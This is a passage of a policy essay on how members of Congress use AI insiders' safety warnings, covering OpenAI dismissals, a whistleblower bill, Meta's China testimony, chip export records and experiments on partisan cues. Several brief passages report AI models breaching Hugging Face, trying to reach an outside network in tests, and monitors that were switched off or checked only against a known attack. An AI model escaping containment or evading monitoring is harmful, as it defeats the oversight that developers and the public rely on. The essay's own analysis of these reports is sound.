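The three may have been whistleblowers in the ordinary sense, since they had raised safety concerns inside the company. Neither side claims that they took a disclosure to Congress, so the case doesn't show what a legislator can do for an insider who comes to an office in confidence. It does show that an indirect mention in a senator's letter offers little protection. Blumenthal cited Korbak's post on 9 September, and OpenAI dismissed Korbak about three weeks later. There is no evidence that the letter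 either caused the dismissal or made OpenAI hesitate.

### The letter of 29 October

Casar promised on 1 October to send OpenAI a demand for transparency. He sent it four weeks later, signed by twenty House Democrats, including himself. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that the letter contained 11 sets of questions and gave OpenAI until 13 November to answer.

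The Democrats asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it a reason for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups or oversight bodies, and they wanted Altman to promise not to dismiss employees who shared safety information. They reasonably hedged by calling the three "apparent whistleblowers", and they included OpenAI's explanation of the dismissals.

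The letter's best evidence concerns a different warning. Citing The New York Times, the Democrats wrote that two OpenAI employees had told executives months before the breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so the models could ship on time. In August, Casar and his colleagues had asked OpenAI whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned it of such an incident. OpenAI's reply of 31 August did not mention these employees, according to the October letter. A journalist uncovered the warning, but because the members had already asked about such warnings, it was also evidence that OpenAI had given Congress an incomplete answer.

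The Democrats also asked OpenAI to keep its pause on its most capable models until independent oversight was in place. OpenAI had stopped training, testing and tool use for these models after a series of security incidents. The Democrats wanted the pause to continue because they thought the incidents came from "alignment issues", meaning that the models did not reliably pursue what their developers intended. If they were right, better containment during tests would not be enough. On the day of the letter, OpenAI announced that its new monitors had flagged the Hugging Face breach more than 30 hours ahead in a replay. That is encouraging, but the replay tested the monitors on an attack that their developers already knew about. It doesn't show how the monitors would handle an unfamiliar attack or how often they would raise false alarms.

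Combining the two requests made the letter harder for a Republican to sign than one about the dismissals alone. A member could believe that OpenAI had treated the researchers badly and still oppose a long pause, particularly one that resembled the bill Casar was sponsoring with Sanders. However, Casar had already linked the two issues in August, when he and his colleagues asked whether OpenAI had resumed training and why it thought that was safe.

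No Republican signed Casar's letter to OpenAI about the dismissals. It is unclear whether Casar invited any to sign, or whether any Republican questioned OpenAI separately, so the lack of Republican signatures doesn't show that Republicans refused to help. Casar may have preferred a letter that said exactly what he wanted. It is also unclear whether OpenAI replied by the deadline.

The timing could also have been either political or practical. Casar sent the letter five days before the congressional elections, when criticism of a large AI company might have helped Democrats, and OpenAI's answer was not due until ten days after the vote. But the Journal's detailed account of the dismissals had come out only that month, and drafting 11 sets of questions and collecting signatures takes time. An OpenAI employee deciding whether to trust Casar could ask his staff when they finished the draft,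 which would be more informative than the letter's date.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X on 8 September that he was leaving Anthropic because the companies were "gambling with our lives". His post went viral without a legislator's help, and Hawley used it in his letter to Altman the next day. Coxon told the Journal that METR's report on the Hugging Face breach had been a turning point for him.

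Because Coxon published his warning first, no congressional office could choose which parts the public saw, or when. Publication also let readers compare Hawley's use of the warning with the original and check the 10 per cent figure, and it let members of both parties respond to the same text at the same time. ABC News reports that lawmakers appeared to be reacting to Coxon's concerns that week, when Hawley opened his investigation and Sanders announced his bill.

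Going public worked for Coxon partly because he was offering an insider's judgement about the industry, which he could state without publishing any documents. The engineer's warning depends on logs and internal messages, which she could not safely post on X. Coxon was also resigning, while she may want to keep her job.

It would be useful to compare how each party treated Coxon as a witness with how it treated the FBI employees in 2023, but his testimony is harder to trace in the public record. In October, CBS News carried a video about an "Anthropic whistleblower" who repeated a warning in testimony. It is not clear whether this was Coxon, where the whistleblower testified or how Republicans and Democrats responded.

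### Has an office selectively leaked an AI disclosure?

Hawley, Blumenthal and Casar based their letters largely on company reports, METR's assessment, news stories and public posts. The letters are therefore good evidence of what they chose to emphasise. Judging by their citations, however, they had few secrets to withhold, and an office with a confidential file could behave very differently.

None of these episodes includes a documented case of a congressional office leaking selected parts of a confidential AI disclosure. The leak that OpenAI investigated went to a news site, and nobody has publicly alleged that it passed through Congress. In 2024 Grassley's office gave reporters the OpenAI whistleblowers' letter to the SEC, but it shared the letter itself rather than a summary.

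These cases are too few to show that such leaks don't happen, and a careful leak would be hard to recognise. The insider usually has the complete file, which would expose such a leak, but she may be unable to publish it without identifying herself or breaking her agreement with her employer.

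## Do legislators turn AI warnings into arguments for industrial policy?

A legislator can publish an insider's warning in full and still use it for a purpose the insider never intended, such as arguing for industrial policy (government action to favour or restrain particular firms, technologies or countries). In AI, the usual argument for such policy is that the United States has to stay ahead of China. An employee who wants her company to fix a fault may find a senator citing her warning in a speech about chip exports.

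### One fact, several policies

Suppose an employee reports that her company protects its model files badly. The files contain the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the owner's permission. Members of Congress could cite her report in support of at least four policies:

- Security rules for companies that hold such files would address the fault she reported.
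- Tighter controls on chip exports could limit the damage from a theft, because a thief needs chips to run the model on a large scale. This helps only if the likely thief is in a country that the controls cover and cannot get enough chips elsewhere.
- Limits on open models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, need a separate argument. Nobody has to steal a published file.
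- Aid to an American competitor would make sense only if the competitor had better security and needed public money to succeed.

These invented figures illustrate how much the policies differ. If the chance of theft this year is 20 per cent and a theft would do $10 billion of damage, the expected loss is $2 billion. Security rules that cut the chance to 5 per cent would reduce the expected loss by $1.5 billion. Chip controls that halve the damage would reduce it by $1 billion if the company leaves the fault alone, but by only $250 million if a repair has already cut the chance to 5 per cent. Limits on open models would not reduce it at all. There may be other reasons to adopt them, but the employee's report is not evidence for those.

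A policy follows from an insider's warning if it would reduce the danger she reported and the case for it would be weaker if she were wrong. If a member of Congress would give the same speech even if the files were perfectly secure, the policy they are arguing for doesn't follow from the warning.

### Foreign theft in S. 1792

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect reports of two kinds of problem, one of which directly involves foreign competition. The U.S. Senate bill defines an "AI security vulnerability" as any lapse in security that "could potentially allow" a person, "including a foreign entity", to acquire emerging AI technology "by theft or other means". The other, an "AI violation", covers AI-related breaches of federal law and failures to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger.

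An employee who reports a security vulnerability needs only a reasonable belief that someone could get hold of the technology. She does not have to show that anyone is in danger, that the company broke a law or that it ignored the problem. However, the definition of a security vulnerability covers only systems that match or exceed the state of the art at the time. If a company left an outdated model on an unsecured server, an employee would probably have to report it as an AI violation and argue that the danger was substantial and specific.

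The bill does not mention China, and the thief could equally be a criminal or an American rival. Coons and Grassley also did not mention China in the statements that Senator Chris Coons's office published when they introduced the bill, although two of the groups endorsing it cited national security. Safety is also a good reason to worry about theft, since a thief could remove a dangerous model's safeguards. The definition therefore does not show that the sponsors wanted an industrial policy.

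It may still affect how employees describe what they know. The engineer who found the eleven-day monitoring gap would have to report it as a failure to respond to a danger. But if the model could have reached the outside network, its files might have been exposed too, and she could instead report a security vulnerability, which is easier to establish. That would be honest if the files were exposed. It would also give a member an easy way to make the warning about Chinese theft, which may have little to do with the engineer's main worry.

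The phrase "other means" could cause disputes. A competitor can copy some of a model's abilities without touching its files by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. A court might have to decide whether a company's failure to stop this is a "lapse in security". Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, cited warnings from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic about such copying in testimony to the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. Like legislators, OpenAI had presented security problems as part of a contest with China when it wrote to the same committee that February about "American-Led, Democratic AI".

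### Sarah Wynn-Williams on Meta and China

On 9 April 2025, Sarah Wynn-Williams testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley. She had worked at Facebook, now Meta, from 2011 to 2017, later as director of global public policy, and had just published a memoir, *Careless People*. An arbitrator had ordered her not to promote the book, under an agreement she signed when she left the company.

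In her prepared statement, Wynn-Williams (2025) told the senators that Meta began briefing the Chinese Communist Party on artificial intelligence and other technologies as early as 2015 to help China outcompete American companies. She drew "a straight line" from these briefings to reports that China was developing military AI with Llama, Meta's family of open models. She also said Llama had "contributed significantly" to Chinese advances such as DeepSeek, whose R1 model had surprised the American industry that January.

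#### What supported the claims about Llama?

Wynn-Williams was at the company in 2015, so she could speak about the briefings from experience. She offered the senators documents describing Meta's "value proposition" to Chinese officials, which included helping China rely less on Cisco and IBM. But she left in 2017, and Meta did not release Llama until 2023. When Hawley asked whether Llama had something to do with DeepSeek, she replied that this had been "widely reported" (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*). The documents that senators displayed did not concern Llama, but a Chinese dissident's Facebook page, censorship tools, user data and advertising aimed at people in distress.

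Wynn-Williams (2025) later made a stronger claim in written answers to Senator Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat. She wrote in *Questions for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams* that DeepSeek's model and Qwen 3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, were both "built on Meta's Llama AI model" and would not have been possible without it. She cited an Amazon post about "DeepSeek-R1 distilled Llama models". DeepSeek made those models by training existing versions of Llama on R1's answers, which passed some of R1's ability to Llama. The distilled models were built on Llama, but this does not show that R1 was, and the post's title does not mention Qwen. DeepSeek's engineers may well have learned from Llama's published design, but that is a much weaker claim.

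The "straight line" is also doubtful. Reuters had reported the previous autumn that Chinese researchers had adapted Llama for military use, and Roll Call's *Whistleblower* (2025) suggests that Wynn-Williams was referring to that report. Anyone could download Llama, so the researchers could have obtained it whether or not Meta had briefed Chinese officials eight years before its release.

Meta called the whistleblower's testimony "divorced from reality and riddled with false claims" and said it did not operate its services in China (Ortutay, 2025, *Meta whistleblower claims tech giant built $18 billion business by aiding China*, Associated Press). This response did not address Llama, but Meta had already responded to concerns about the model in 2024. A spokesman said then that the alleged role of a "single and outdated version" was irrelevant because China was investing so heavily in its own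 technology (quoted in Slashdot, *Facebook Whistleblower Alleges Meta's AI Model Llama Was Used to Help DeepSeek*). Meta was disputing the importance of the Chinese work more than its existence.

#### Which claims did members repeat?

While questioning Wynn-Williams, Hawley said that Meta was briefing Chinese officials "on this model", meaning Llama, and asked whether that had helped lead to DeepSeek. She had not said that anyone at Meta briefed officials on Llama, but she did not correct him.

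Senator Josh Hawley was more careful in writing. His office's *Hawley Hosts Facebook Whistleblower, Exposes Company’s Stunning Complicity with China* (2025) emphasised Meta's plans to store user data in China, for which the committee had documents, and its efforts to silence the witness. In a letter to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, which his office published as *We Look Forward to Hearing the Truth* (2025), Hawley repeated the claims about AI briefings and military use but left out DeepSeek. Ortutay also reported the briefings without the DeepSeek claim, while Slashdot put DeepSeek in its headline and The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, repeated the claim. The DeepSeek claim, which had the weakest support, thus reached the public partly through the press, with little help from Hawley's office.

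No senator at the hearing called for limits on open models or for new export controls. They mostly promoted bills they already supported:

- Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, cited the arbitrator's order as a reason to end forced arbitration. This follows closely from the evidence, because the arbitrator had silenced the witness in front of him.
- Dick Durbin, a Democrat, wanted to end Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what users post. The evidence about China did little to support this.
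- Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, recalled that opponents of her competition bill had said it would help China defeat American technology companies. She used the testimony to question whether Meta was an honest judge of American interests.

Klobuchar's argument could discredit Meta without showing that her bill was harmless. She offered better evidence when she said the heads of the FBI and the CIA had told her such a bill would not damage national security.

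Wynn-Williams also suggested that Meta might benefit if a Chinese open model threatened to dominate, because the company could then present Llama as the open model that America needed. She did not offer a document showing that Meta had planned this, but Zuckerberg has since made a similar argument. In August 2026, he called Meta's commitment to open models critical to challenging the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot, and urged Washington to support American efforts, according to Fortune (2026). He was asking the government to support Meta's open models because of the same rivalry with China that had been a reason to distrust them at the hearing.

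### The chip licences released in November 2026

Members can also argue for an industrial policy using official records, without an insider's help. On 19 November 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used the Export Control Reform Act to release Commerce Department records of applications by Nvidia and AMD to sell AI chips in China. The administration had given the records to his committee.

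Mast had a bill to promote as the lead sponsor of H.R. 6875, the AI OVERWATCH Act. He had said in February that he wanted "no Chinese military end-users" of American AI technology, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chip Sale Limits to China Is Top Priority for House Chair* (2026). When he released the records, members were trying to add parts of his bill to the annual defence bill, and Nvidia's chief executive had resigned a week earlier.

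The companies had asked to export 3.4 million chips and the department had approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The committee said the approvals included sales to "Chinese Military Companies like Alibaba and Tencent", and that Nvidia had asked to rely on possible smuggling fronts. Its statement omitted two facts that would have weakened the impression:

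- The records marked the approved orders "not shipped", as Mathur (2026), in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*, pointed out.
- Alibaba was not formally on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies when the department approved its licences. The Pentagon briefly added it in February, withdrew the list and included it again in June, according to Eastland and Ford, in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*.

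Tencent had been on the list since January 2025, and the department approved 150,000 chips for it anyway. The committee's strongest example therefore survives.

The phrase "not shipped" could mislead readers too, because the records ended in May. Eastland and Ford report that Nvidia received $2.4 billion from selling H200 chips to China in the three months to October, before it stopped shipping them. Citing only the May records to defend the administration would have been as selective as Mast's statement.

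Mast published the documents with his statement, so reporters found the omissions within a day. The records were also directly relevant to the policy he wanted, because the dispute was about how the government licensed chips. But they could not show whether the sales would have strengthened China's military, or whether a ban would mainly help Chinese chipmakers.

His release also embarrassed his own party's administration. Roll Call (2026) reports that in January David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had endorsed a post claiming that Mast's bill would handicap President Trump. Democrats on the committee supported the bill after an amendment, according to *Mast bill to expand chips oversight advances in House* (2026), from Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove's office.

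Before this dispute, the Republican Michael McCaul had already requested licensing data from the Biden administration, as Export Compliance Daily reported in *McCaul Seeks BIS Licensing, Operating Info in Oversight Push* (2022). Two Democrats demanded information from the Trump administration about its decision to allow H200 sales, in a letter published by Representative Gregory Meeks's office. A member's commitment to a trade policy can thus distort a release even when it works against the member's party.

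### Do safety warnings help large AI companies?

Some critics say that large AI developers exaggerate dangers to obtain rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. This would be regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to serve itself. In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic on X of pursuing regulatory capture by stirring up fear, and blamed it for a wave of state regulation that he thought was harming start-ups. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company favoured a national standard and had supported a California safety law that exempted smaller companies from its main requirements.

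A rule's design largely determines whether it has the effect Sacks described. Suppose compliance costs $5 million a year. A start-up with revenue of $20 million would spend a quarter of its revenue on compliance, while a company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.025 per cent. If the rule exempts companies with revenue below $500 million, the start-up pays nothing and no covered company pays more than 1 per cent of its revenue. Amodei's reply is therefore a good answer about the California law, but it does not show that every rule Anthropic supports would be equally harmless to competitors.

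Others have made similar charges. Wynn-Williams wrote in her answers to Booker that Meta tried to shape regulation into a "moat" that competitors could not afford to cross. In his 2026 essay, Zuckerberg argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI, which Fortune interpreted as a jab at OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta competes with both, so he has a commercial motive of his own, which is a reason to check his claim but does not show that it is false.

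The charge fits a company's warnings better than an employee's. The engineer is accusing her own employer, which would presumably prefer her to stay quiet. She could still have a financial interest, such as shares in a competitor. A warning about the whole industry might also lead to rules that protect its largest members. But neither possibility would make her logs less accurate. S. 1792 would also be a poor way to keep out competitors because, although it covers employers of every size, it costs them little unless they punish someone for reporting.

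### State laws, data centres and money

A company facing safety laws in many states may welcome a federal law that overrides them. The draft that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026 would override for three years state laws on how developers build AI models, but leave state rules on how people use AI in place (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Federal rules would replace the safety laws for advanced models in California, New York and Illinois. Developers of the most capable models would have to report safety incidents and submit to outside review.

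A warning about a dangerous model supports the reporting and review, which might have caught the fault. It gives much less support to overriding state laws, since a state inspector might have caught the fault too. The main argument for the override is that companies need one set of rules for a national market, and that argument would be equally strong if every model were safe. Thierer, a policy analyst, made a version of it when he urged Congress to impose a "learning period moratorium" on excessive AI regulation. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan has since been working on a version of the override that would apply only to state laws weaker than the federal one. This would better protect the public from a weak federal law, but companies would lose some of the uniformity they want.

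An employee of an AI company in California has a personal stake in this dispute because the state's protections for AI whistleblowers are part of its safety law for advanced models. A federal replacement for that law could weaken or remove those protections. The June draft contained its own whistleblower protections, and an employee would need to compare the two sets before relying on either.

Members also cite the rivalry with China, and not always to oppose regulation. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena that competition with China was the argument he heard against safety rules. He instead planned a bill to let American AI companies and universities work with Chinese counterparts on safety tests.

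Local interests may also influence members. Liccardo planned another bill to help communities negotiate with data centre developers, and an NBC exit poll in November found that AI and data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters. The poll combined the two subjects, so it cannot show whether voters feared dangerous models or disliked having a data centre nearby. A member who cites a safety warning in a speech against a local data centre has probably attached the warning to a separate issue, unless it concerns that site.

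The evidence on money is weaker. At the 2025 hearing, Blumenthal accused Meta of trying to "buy" its way out of accountability and cited its $1 million donation to Trump's inaugural fund. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, complained that Meta had spent millions lobbying against a children's online safety bill, which passed the Senate 91 to 3 and then failed in the House. Neither senator showed that the money changed a vote, and an inaugural donation is not a contribution to a member's campaign. None of these cases provides evidence that a contribution or a data centre changed how a member handled an AI safety warning. An employee can look up who funds a legislator, but if her employer is a donor, she can't tell from the donation alone whether it bought the legislator's support or rewarded someone who already agreed with the company.

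## Does a partisan messenger make a technical warning less believable?

Even if a legislator checks the engineer's file carefully and publishes all of it, some people will doubt the warning because of the legislator's party. Most members of the public will learn of it from a headline that names the politician. Other legislators have to consider their own leaders and voters when deciding whether to sign a letter or vote for a subpoena. Technical experts depend least on the legislator's word because they can read a log or rerun a test.

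Belief in the claim, trust in the whistleblower and support for a policy are separate. A Republican voter could accept that the monitor was off for eleven days, but distrust the engineer for going to a Democrat and oppose new AI rules. Experiments suggest that party labels affect these three responses by very different amounts. Nearly all of these experiments tested ordinary adults or students, so they are only indirect evidence about legislators and experts.

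### Party labels and policies

The best-known experiments on party labels found a very large effect on support for policies. Cohen (2003), in *Party Over Policy*, gave 79 students with strong political views a made-up newspaper report about a state welfare plan. Some read about a generous plan that paid almost $800 a month to a family with one child, and others about a harsh one that paid $250. In the report, 95 per cent of either House Democrats or House Republicans supported the plan. The students rated the plan from 1 to 7.

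Liberal students rated the welfare plan 5.46 on average if Democrats backed it and 3.15 if Republicans did. Conservatives rated it 5.49 with Republican backing and 2.69 with Democratic backing. The plan's generosity had no direct effect on either group's ratings. In a second experiment, with 54 liberals, those who saw no party label preferred the generous plan to the harsh one, 4.75 to 3.31. Those who saw labels preferred a harsh plan backed by Democrats to a generous one backed by Republicans, 5.00 to 3.20. Students who said they knew a lot about welfare followed their party as much as the others did.

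The students didn't think their party had influenced them. In the first experiment, they said the details of the plan mattered much more to their opinion than what Democrats or Republicans believed. So asking voters if they care which senator released a file would be a poor way to find out whether it influences them.

Cohen's last experiment is the most relevant to a technical warning. He described a job-training programme to 49 liberal students and told some of them that Democrats opposed it. Those students were more likely to imagine that the programme offered menial work and less likely to imagine good jobs. The label had little effect on how they judged less ambiguous features, such as compulsory participation. Some of the students also read scientific evidence that the programme worked. They rated this evidence as equally strong whether or not they had been told that Democrats opposed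 the programme, but reading it did not measurably reduce the label's effect on their support.

This suggests that a precise claim is harder to reinterpret than a vague one. If a warning says "The model tried to escape," readers have to imagine what happened, and may pick a version that suits their party. They have less to fill in if it says "The model tried to reach the outside network in 3 of 200 recorded runs." But precision may help readers keep believing the claim without making them any more likely to support a new rule.

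These were small groups of committed partisans, and the researcher measured support for welfare plans rather than belief in a test result. A party's support for a welfare plan is evidence of whether the plan fits its voters' values, so following the party can be a sensible shortcut. A party's position is much weaker evidence of whether a company switched off a monitor.

### Trust in the source

Politics can damage trust in a source much more than it damages belief in what the source reports. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, studied the effect of the journal *Nature* endorsing Joe Biden for president in 2020. In the summer of 2021, half of the 4,260 American participants read about the endorsement, while the others read about the journal's new visual design. Zhang analysed the answers of the 3,885 who preferred either Biden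 or Trump.

Reading about the endorsement lowered Trump supporters' ratings of how well informed *Nature* was by 0.85 standard deviations, and their ratings of its impartiality by 0.63. A fall of 0.85 standard deviations is roughly enough to move someone from the middle of a group to its bottom fifth. Biden supporters barely changed their ratings.

Trump supporters' ratings of American scientists in general fell much less, by 0.13 standard deviations for being informed and 0.16 for being unbiased. Participants also read a statement, attributed to *Nature*, that 97 per cent of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. Trump supporters who knew of the endorsement were not significantly less likely to believe the statement or to believe in human-caused climate change.

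That result is only partly reassuring for an AI whistleblower. Most Americans had heard about climate change for years before the experiment, so one more statement from *Nature* was unlikely to change their views. But they will have no settled opinion about whether a particular AI model tried to reach an outside network, so what they believe may depend more on who tells them.

The endorsement also made Trump supporters less willing to look at evidence from *Nature*. Zhang offered participants articles from several sources about how well vaccines worked against new variants of COVID-19. Among Trump supporters who had not read about the endorsement, 37.1 per cent asked for the *Nature* article. Reading about the endorsement reduced this by 14.2 percentage points, to about 23 per cent. A partisan messenger could similarly discourage people from opening the engineer's logs, including people who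 would have found them convincing.

Unlike a journal that endorses a candidate, an employee who hands a file to a senator has not taken a side in an election. Zhang contrasts his results with an experiment by Kotcher and colleagues, in which climate scientists lost little or no credibility by arguing for a policy. The employee would probably lose less trust by asking Congress to require better monitoring than by supporting the senator's re-election.

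*Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* describes an experiment on another unfamiliar technology, solar geoengineering, which means cooling the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space. Americans received information about it from messengers of either party. A messenger from their own party, rather than the other, raised Republicans' trust in the messenger from 3.04 to 4.07 on a scale of 0 to 10, and Democrats' from 4.51 to 5.77. It raised support for geoengineering by only 0.37 points among Republicans and 0.41 among Democrats, about a third of the increase in trust.

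If AI warnings work similarly, people of the other party would distrust the senator much more and support the senator's proposal slightly less. However, geoengineering is a proposal, not an accusation against a company. The engineer's reputation might suffer along with the senator's, because voters who decide that the senator is lying may assume that the engineer is helping.

### Do arguments still work when party leaders oppose them?

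Improving the evidence would do little good if party loyalty stopped people from listening. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), in *Partisans’ receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, tested whether it does in a large survey experiment on 24 policy issues. They gave Americans 48 messages containing arguments and evidence, and told some of them that their own party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite view.

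The messages were about as persuasive with the leader's opposition as without it. Rand explains in *Have we become too partisan to be swayed* that people treated the leader's position and the argument as "two separate pieces of evidence" and combined them. In *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, Brailey and Kelly reproduced the main results and found that they held up under several further checks.

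Suppose, for example, that an argument raises support for mandatory monitoring by 5 percentage points, and opposition from a voter's own party leader lowers it by 8. If people combine the two, support falls by 3 points, rather than the 8 it would fall if loyalty made them ignore the argument. So an engineer whose warning meets fierce opposition from one party may still be persuading some of its voters, even if polls show their support falling.

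This finding is hard to reconcile with Cohen's, in which a policy's content had no direct effect once it carried a party label. The later experiment is the better guide because it covered many real issues and did not rely on a few dozen strongly partisan students. But it presented the leaders' positions without supporting arguments. In a real dispute, a party leader would probably add that the engineer was disgruntled or that her test was unrealistic, and partisan media would repeat the criticism.

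Clear information about a policy may also make people rely less on party cues, as it did in a study by Ryan McKay and a colleague at Royal Holloway, University of London, described in NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026). Encouraging participants to think harder about politics made no measurable difference. A senator would therefore do better to explain plainly what the logs contain than to ask voters to put party aside.

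The largest set of experiments comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Endorsements vs. information*, Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues (2025) analysed ten experiments with 85,191 respondents on how people reacted to endorsements, official guidance and factual information. In October 2020, telling people that Trump had endorsed a vaccine lowered the share who intended to take it by about 9 percentage points. The endorsement made Democrats less willing to take the vaccine and strong Republicans more willing.

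Facts and guidance, by contrast, moved Republicans and Democrats by similar amounts in two experiments. In June 2021, support for a mask policy rose by 6 points when people learned that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, recommended it. In October 2022, information about an expected winter surge and the value of boosters raised the share of people who intended to get a booster by more than 8 points. Some of the other information had little effect on anyone, and in two of the five information experiments the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a 10-point difference between the parties.

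The results for Anthony Fauci, then a senior government scientist, show that the public may stop seeing an expert as neutral. In October 2020 his endorsement raised intentions to take the vaccine by 5.5 points, with no clear difference between the parties. By April 2021 Trump had begun to criticise him strongly, and the estimated effect of his endorsement was slightly negative and indistinguishable from zero. The April experiment included only people who had not yet had a vaccine, so Trump's criticism may not explain the change. Still, an expert who vouches for an AI whistleblower could also become a political target.

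### What happened to climate science?

Experiments usually measure the effect of a single message within minutes. But a warning about AI may become partisan over years, as each party's politicians take positions and voters learn which side they are supposed to be on.

Republicans have become much more sceptical of climate science since the 1990s. One explanation is that Republican politicians and conservative media told them to doubt it. *Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula, 2020) argues that Democratic politicians also contributed, because Republicans reacted against a cause they heard Democrats promoting. The paper measures climate scepticism using nearly 200 opinion polls, quarterly for 2001 to 2014 and annually for 1986 to 2014, and compares it with the messages in news coverage.

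According to Big Think, scepticism among Republican voters rose after Democratic politicians spoke more often in support of climate science, but changes in opinion did not predict changes in what the politicians said. This makes it less likely that the politicians were merely reacting to voters. However, something else could have caused both. For example, a climate bill might prompt Democrats to make speeches and later prompt oil companies or conservative commentators to attack the science. The polls describe the public as a whole, so they can't show whether the people who became more sceptical had heard Democrats speak. There were also few periods to compare, with at most 56 quarters and 29 years.

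Merkley and Stecula added an experiment to deal with some of these problems, in which they showed nearly 3,000 adults a statement about the scientific consensus along with a cue from a Republican or a Democrat. The results supported their account. The experiment is good evidence that a cue can immediately make some people more sceptical, but it can't show how much of a change in opinion over decades came from such cues.

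If members of one party talk about the dangers of AI much more than members of the other, the public may come to see AI safety as that party's issue. A single engineer has little control over this. Her senator's press release would be one message among thousands, and it would probably affect what people think of her own case more than which party they associate with AI safety.

### Has AI become a party issue?

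In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey, about half of Republicans and half of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. But Republicans were more likely than Democrats to trust the United States to regulate AI effectively, which may partly reflect who was president.

These answers measure general worry, which could be about jobs, schools or fake videos rather than dangerous models. They also predate the breach of Hugging Face and Trump's dismissal of AI safety warnings as a "hoax". A cue like that could start a partisan split, although many of his voters may already have formed opinions about AI. The November 2026 exit poll combined AI with data centres, so it can't show how far the parties had diverged over safety.

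The polls were about AI, but the experiments were about other subjects: welfare (Cohen), a journal's endorsement (Zhang), a range of policies (Tappin and colleagues) and COVID-19 (Baxter-King and colleagues). No experiment appears to have shown people the same AI test results and varied only the party of the legislator who released them. Such an experiment would be fairly cheap to run. It should measure separately whether people believed the results, trusted the employee and wanted a new law.

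The other experiments are a poor guide to how people would respond to a partisan warning about AI. If people have not yet learned a party line on AI, they have less reason to reject a warning because a Democrat or a Republican delivers it. But they also know little about the technology and may welcome any guidance, so the first prominent politicians to take up a warning could influence opinion more than they would on abortion or taxes, where most voters already know what they think.

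### Why is a warning from an unlikely source more persuasive?

A legislator's known bias can make a warning more credible if the legislator speaks against that bias. The political scientist Randall Calvert set out the reasoning in a formal model in 1985. If an adviser who is known to favour a policy recommends against it, the adviser must have seen something serious enough to overcome the bias. Such advice can be "enough to reverse prior preferences", in Calvert's words, quoted in *Rumors and Health Care Reform* (Berinsky, 2015). The same adviser's support for the policy would have been much less informative, because everyone expected it.

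Suppose a voter thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a company's new model is dangerous, and two senators have seen the evidence. One, a long-standing critic of the company, would issue a warning with probability 0.95 if the model were dangerous and 0.70 if it were not. The other, an ally of the company, would do so with probability 0.60 if the model were dangerous and 0.10 if it were not.

- If the critic issues a warning, the probability of danger becomes (0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.70) = 0.19/0.75, or about 25 per cent.
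- If the ally does, it becomes (0.20 × 0.60) / (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.10) = 0.12/0.20, or 60 per cent.

The critic's warning hardly changes the voter's mind, even though the critic is more likely than the ally to speak up about a real danger. If the voter would support delaying the model's release only if she thought danger was more likely than not, only the ally's warning would persuade her.

Silence, by contrast, is stronger evidence when it comes from the critic. If the voter knows that the critic has examined the evidence and has nothing to report, her estimate falls to 4 per cent. The same silence from the ally lowers it only to 10 per cent, because an ally might well keep quiet about a real danger.

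The main drawback of taking a warning to an ally is that the ally may stay silent. An engineer who is sure that the danger is real has a 95 per cent chance of getting a public warning from the critic but only a 60 per cent chance from the ally. In this example the ally is still the better choice if she wants to persuade the voter. If the public never learns about a senator's silence, the voter's estimate will average 0.60 × 60 + 0.40 × 20 = 44 per cent with the ally and about 25 per cent with the critic. If the ally were only 10 per cent likely to speak up, a warning from the ally would be even more persuasive, but the engineer would usually get no public warning.

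The example also shows how voters of different parties can start with the same estimate of the danger and reasonably draw different conclusions from the same warning, because they disagree about the senator who gives it. Opponents may think the senator would attack the company almost regardless of the evidence, with probability 0.95 if the danger is real and 0.90 if it is not. For them, the warning raises a 20 per cent estimate to only 21 per cent. Supporters may put the probabilities at 0.90 and 0.20, which raises the same estimate to 53 per cent.

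#### Do people respond to unlikely sources in practice?

Berinsky tested the idea using a false rumour that President Obama's health law would require elderly patients to discuss euthanasia with government officials. He names Grassley among the prominent Republicans who had promoted similar claims. Grassley's good record of protecting whistleblowers therefore does not guarantee that he will be right about the substance of a disclosure.

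A May 2010 experiment divided 1,701 American adults into five groups. One group read nothing, while the others read news stories containing the rumour, with or without corrections. The non-partisan correction quoted the American Medical Association and a group representing retired people. Two of the stories added a statement by a politician who had helped draft the relevant provisions, either the Republican John Isakson or the Democrat Earl Blumenauer. The results below cover only the roughly half of participants who passed two attention checks, and the figures for a week later include only those who answered a second survey.

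| What people read | Rejected the rumour at once | Rejected it about a week later | Supported the health law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57% | 57% | 51% |
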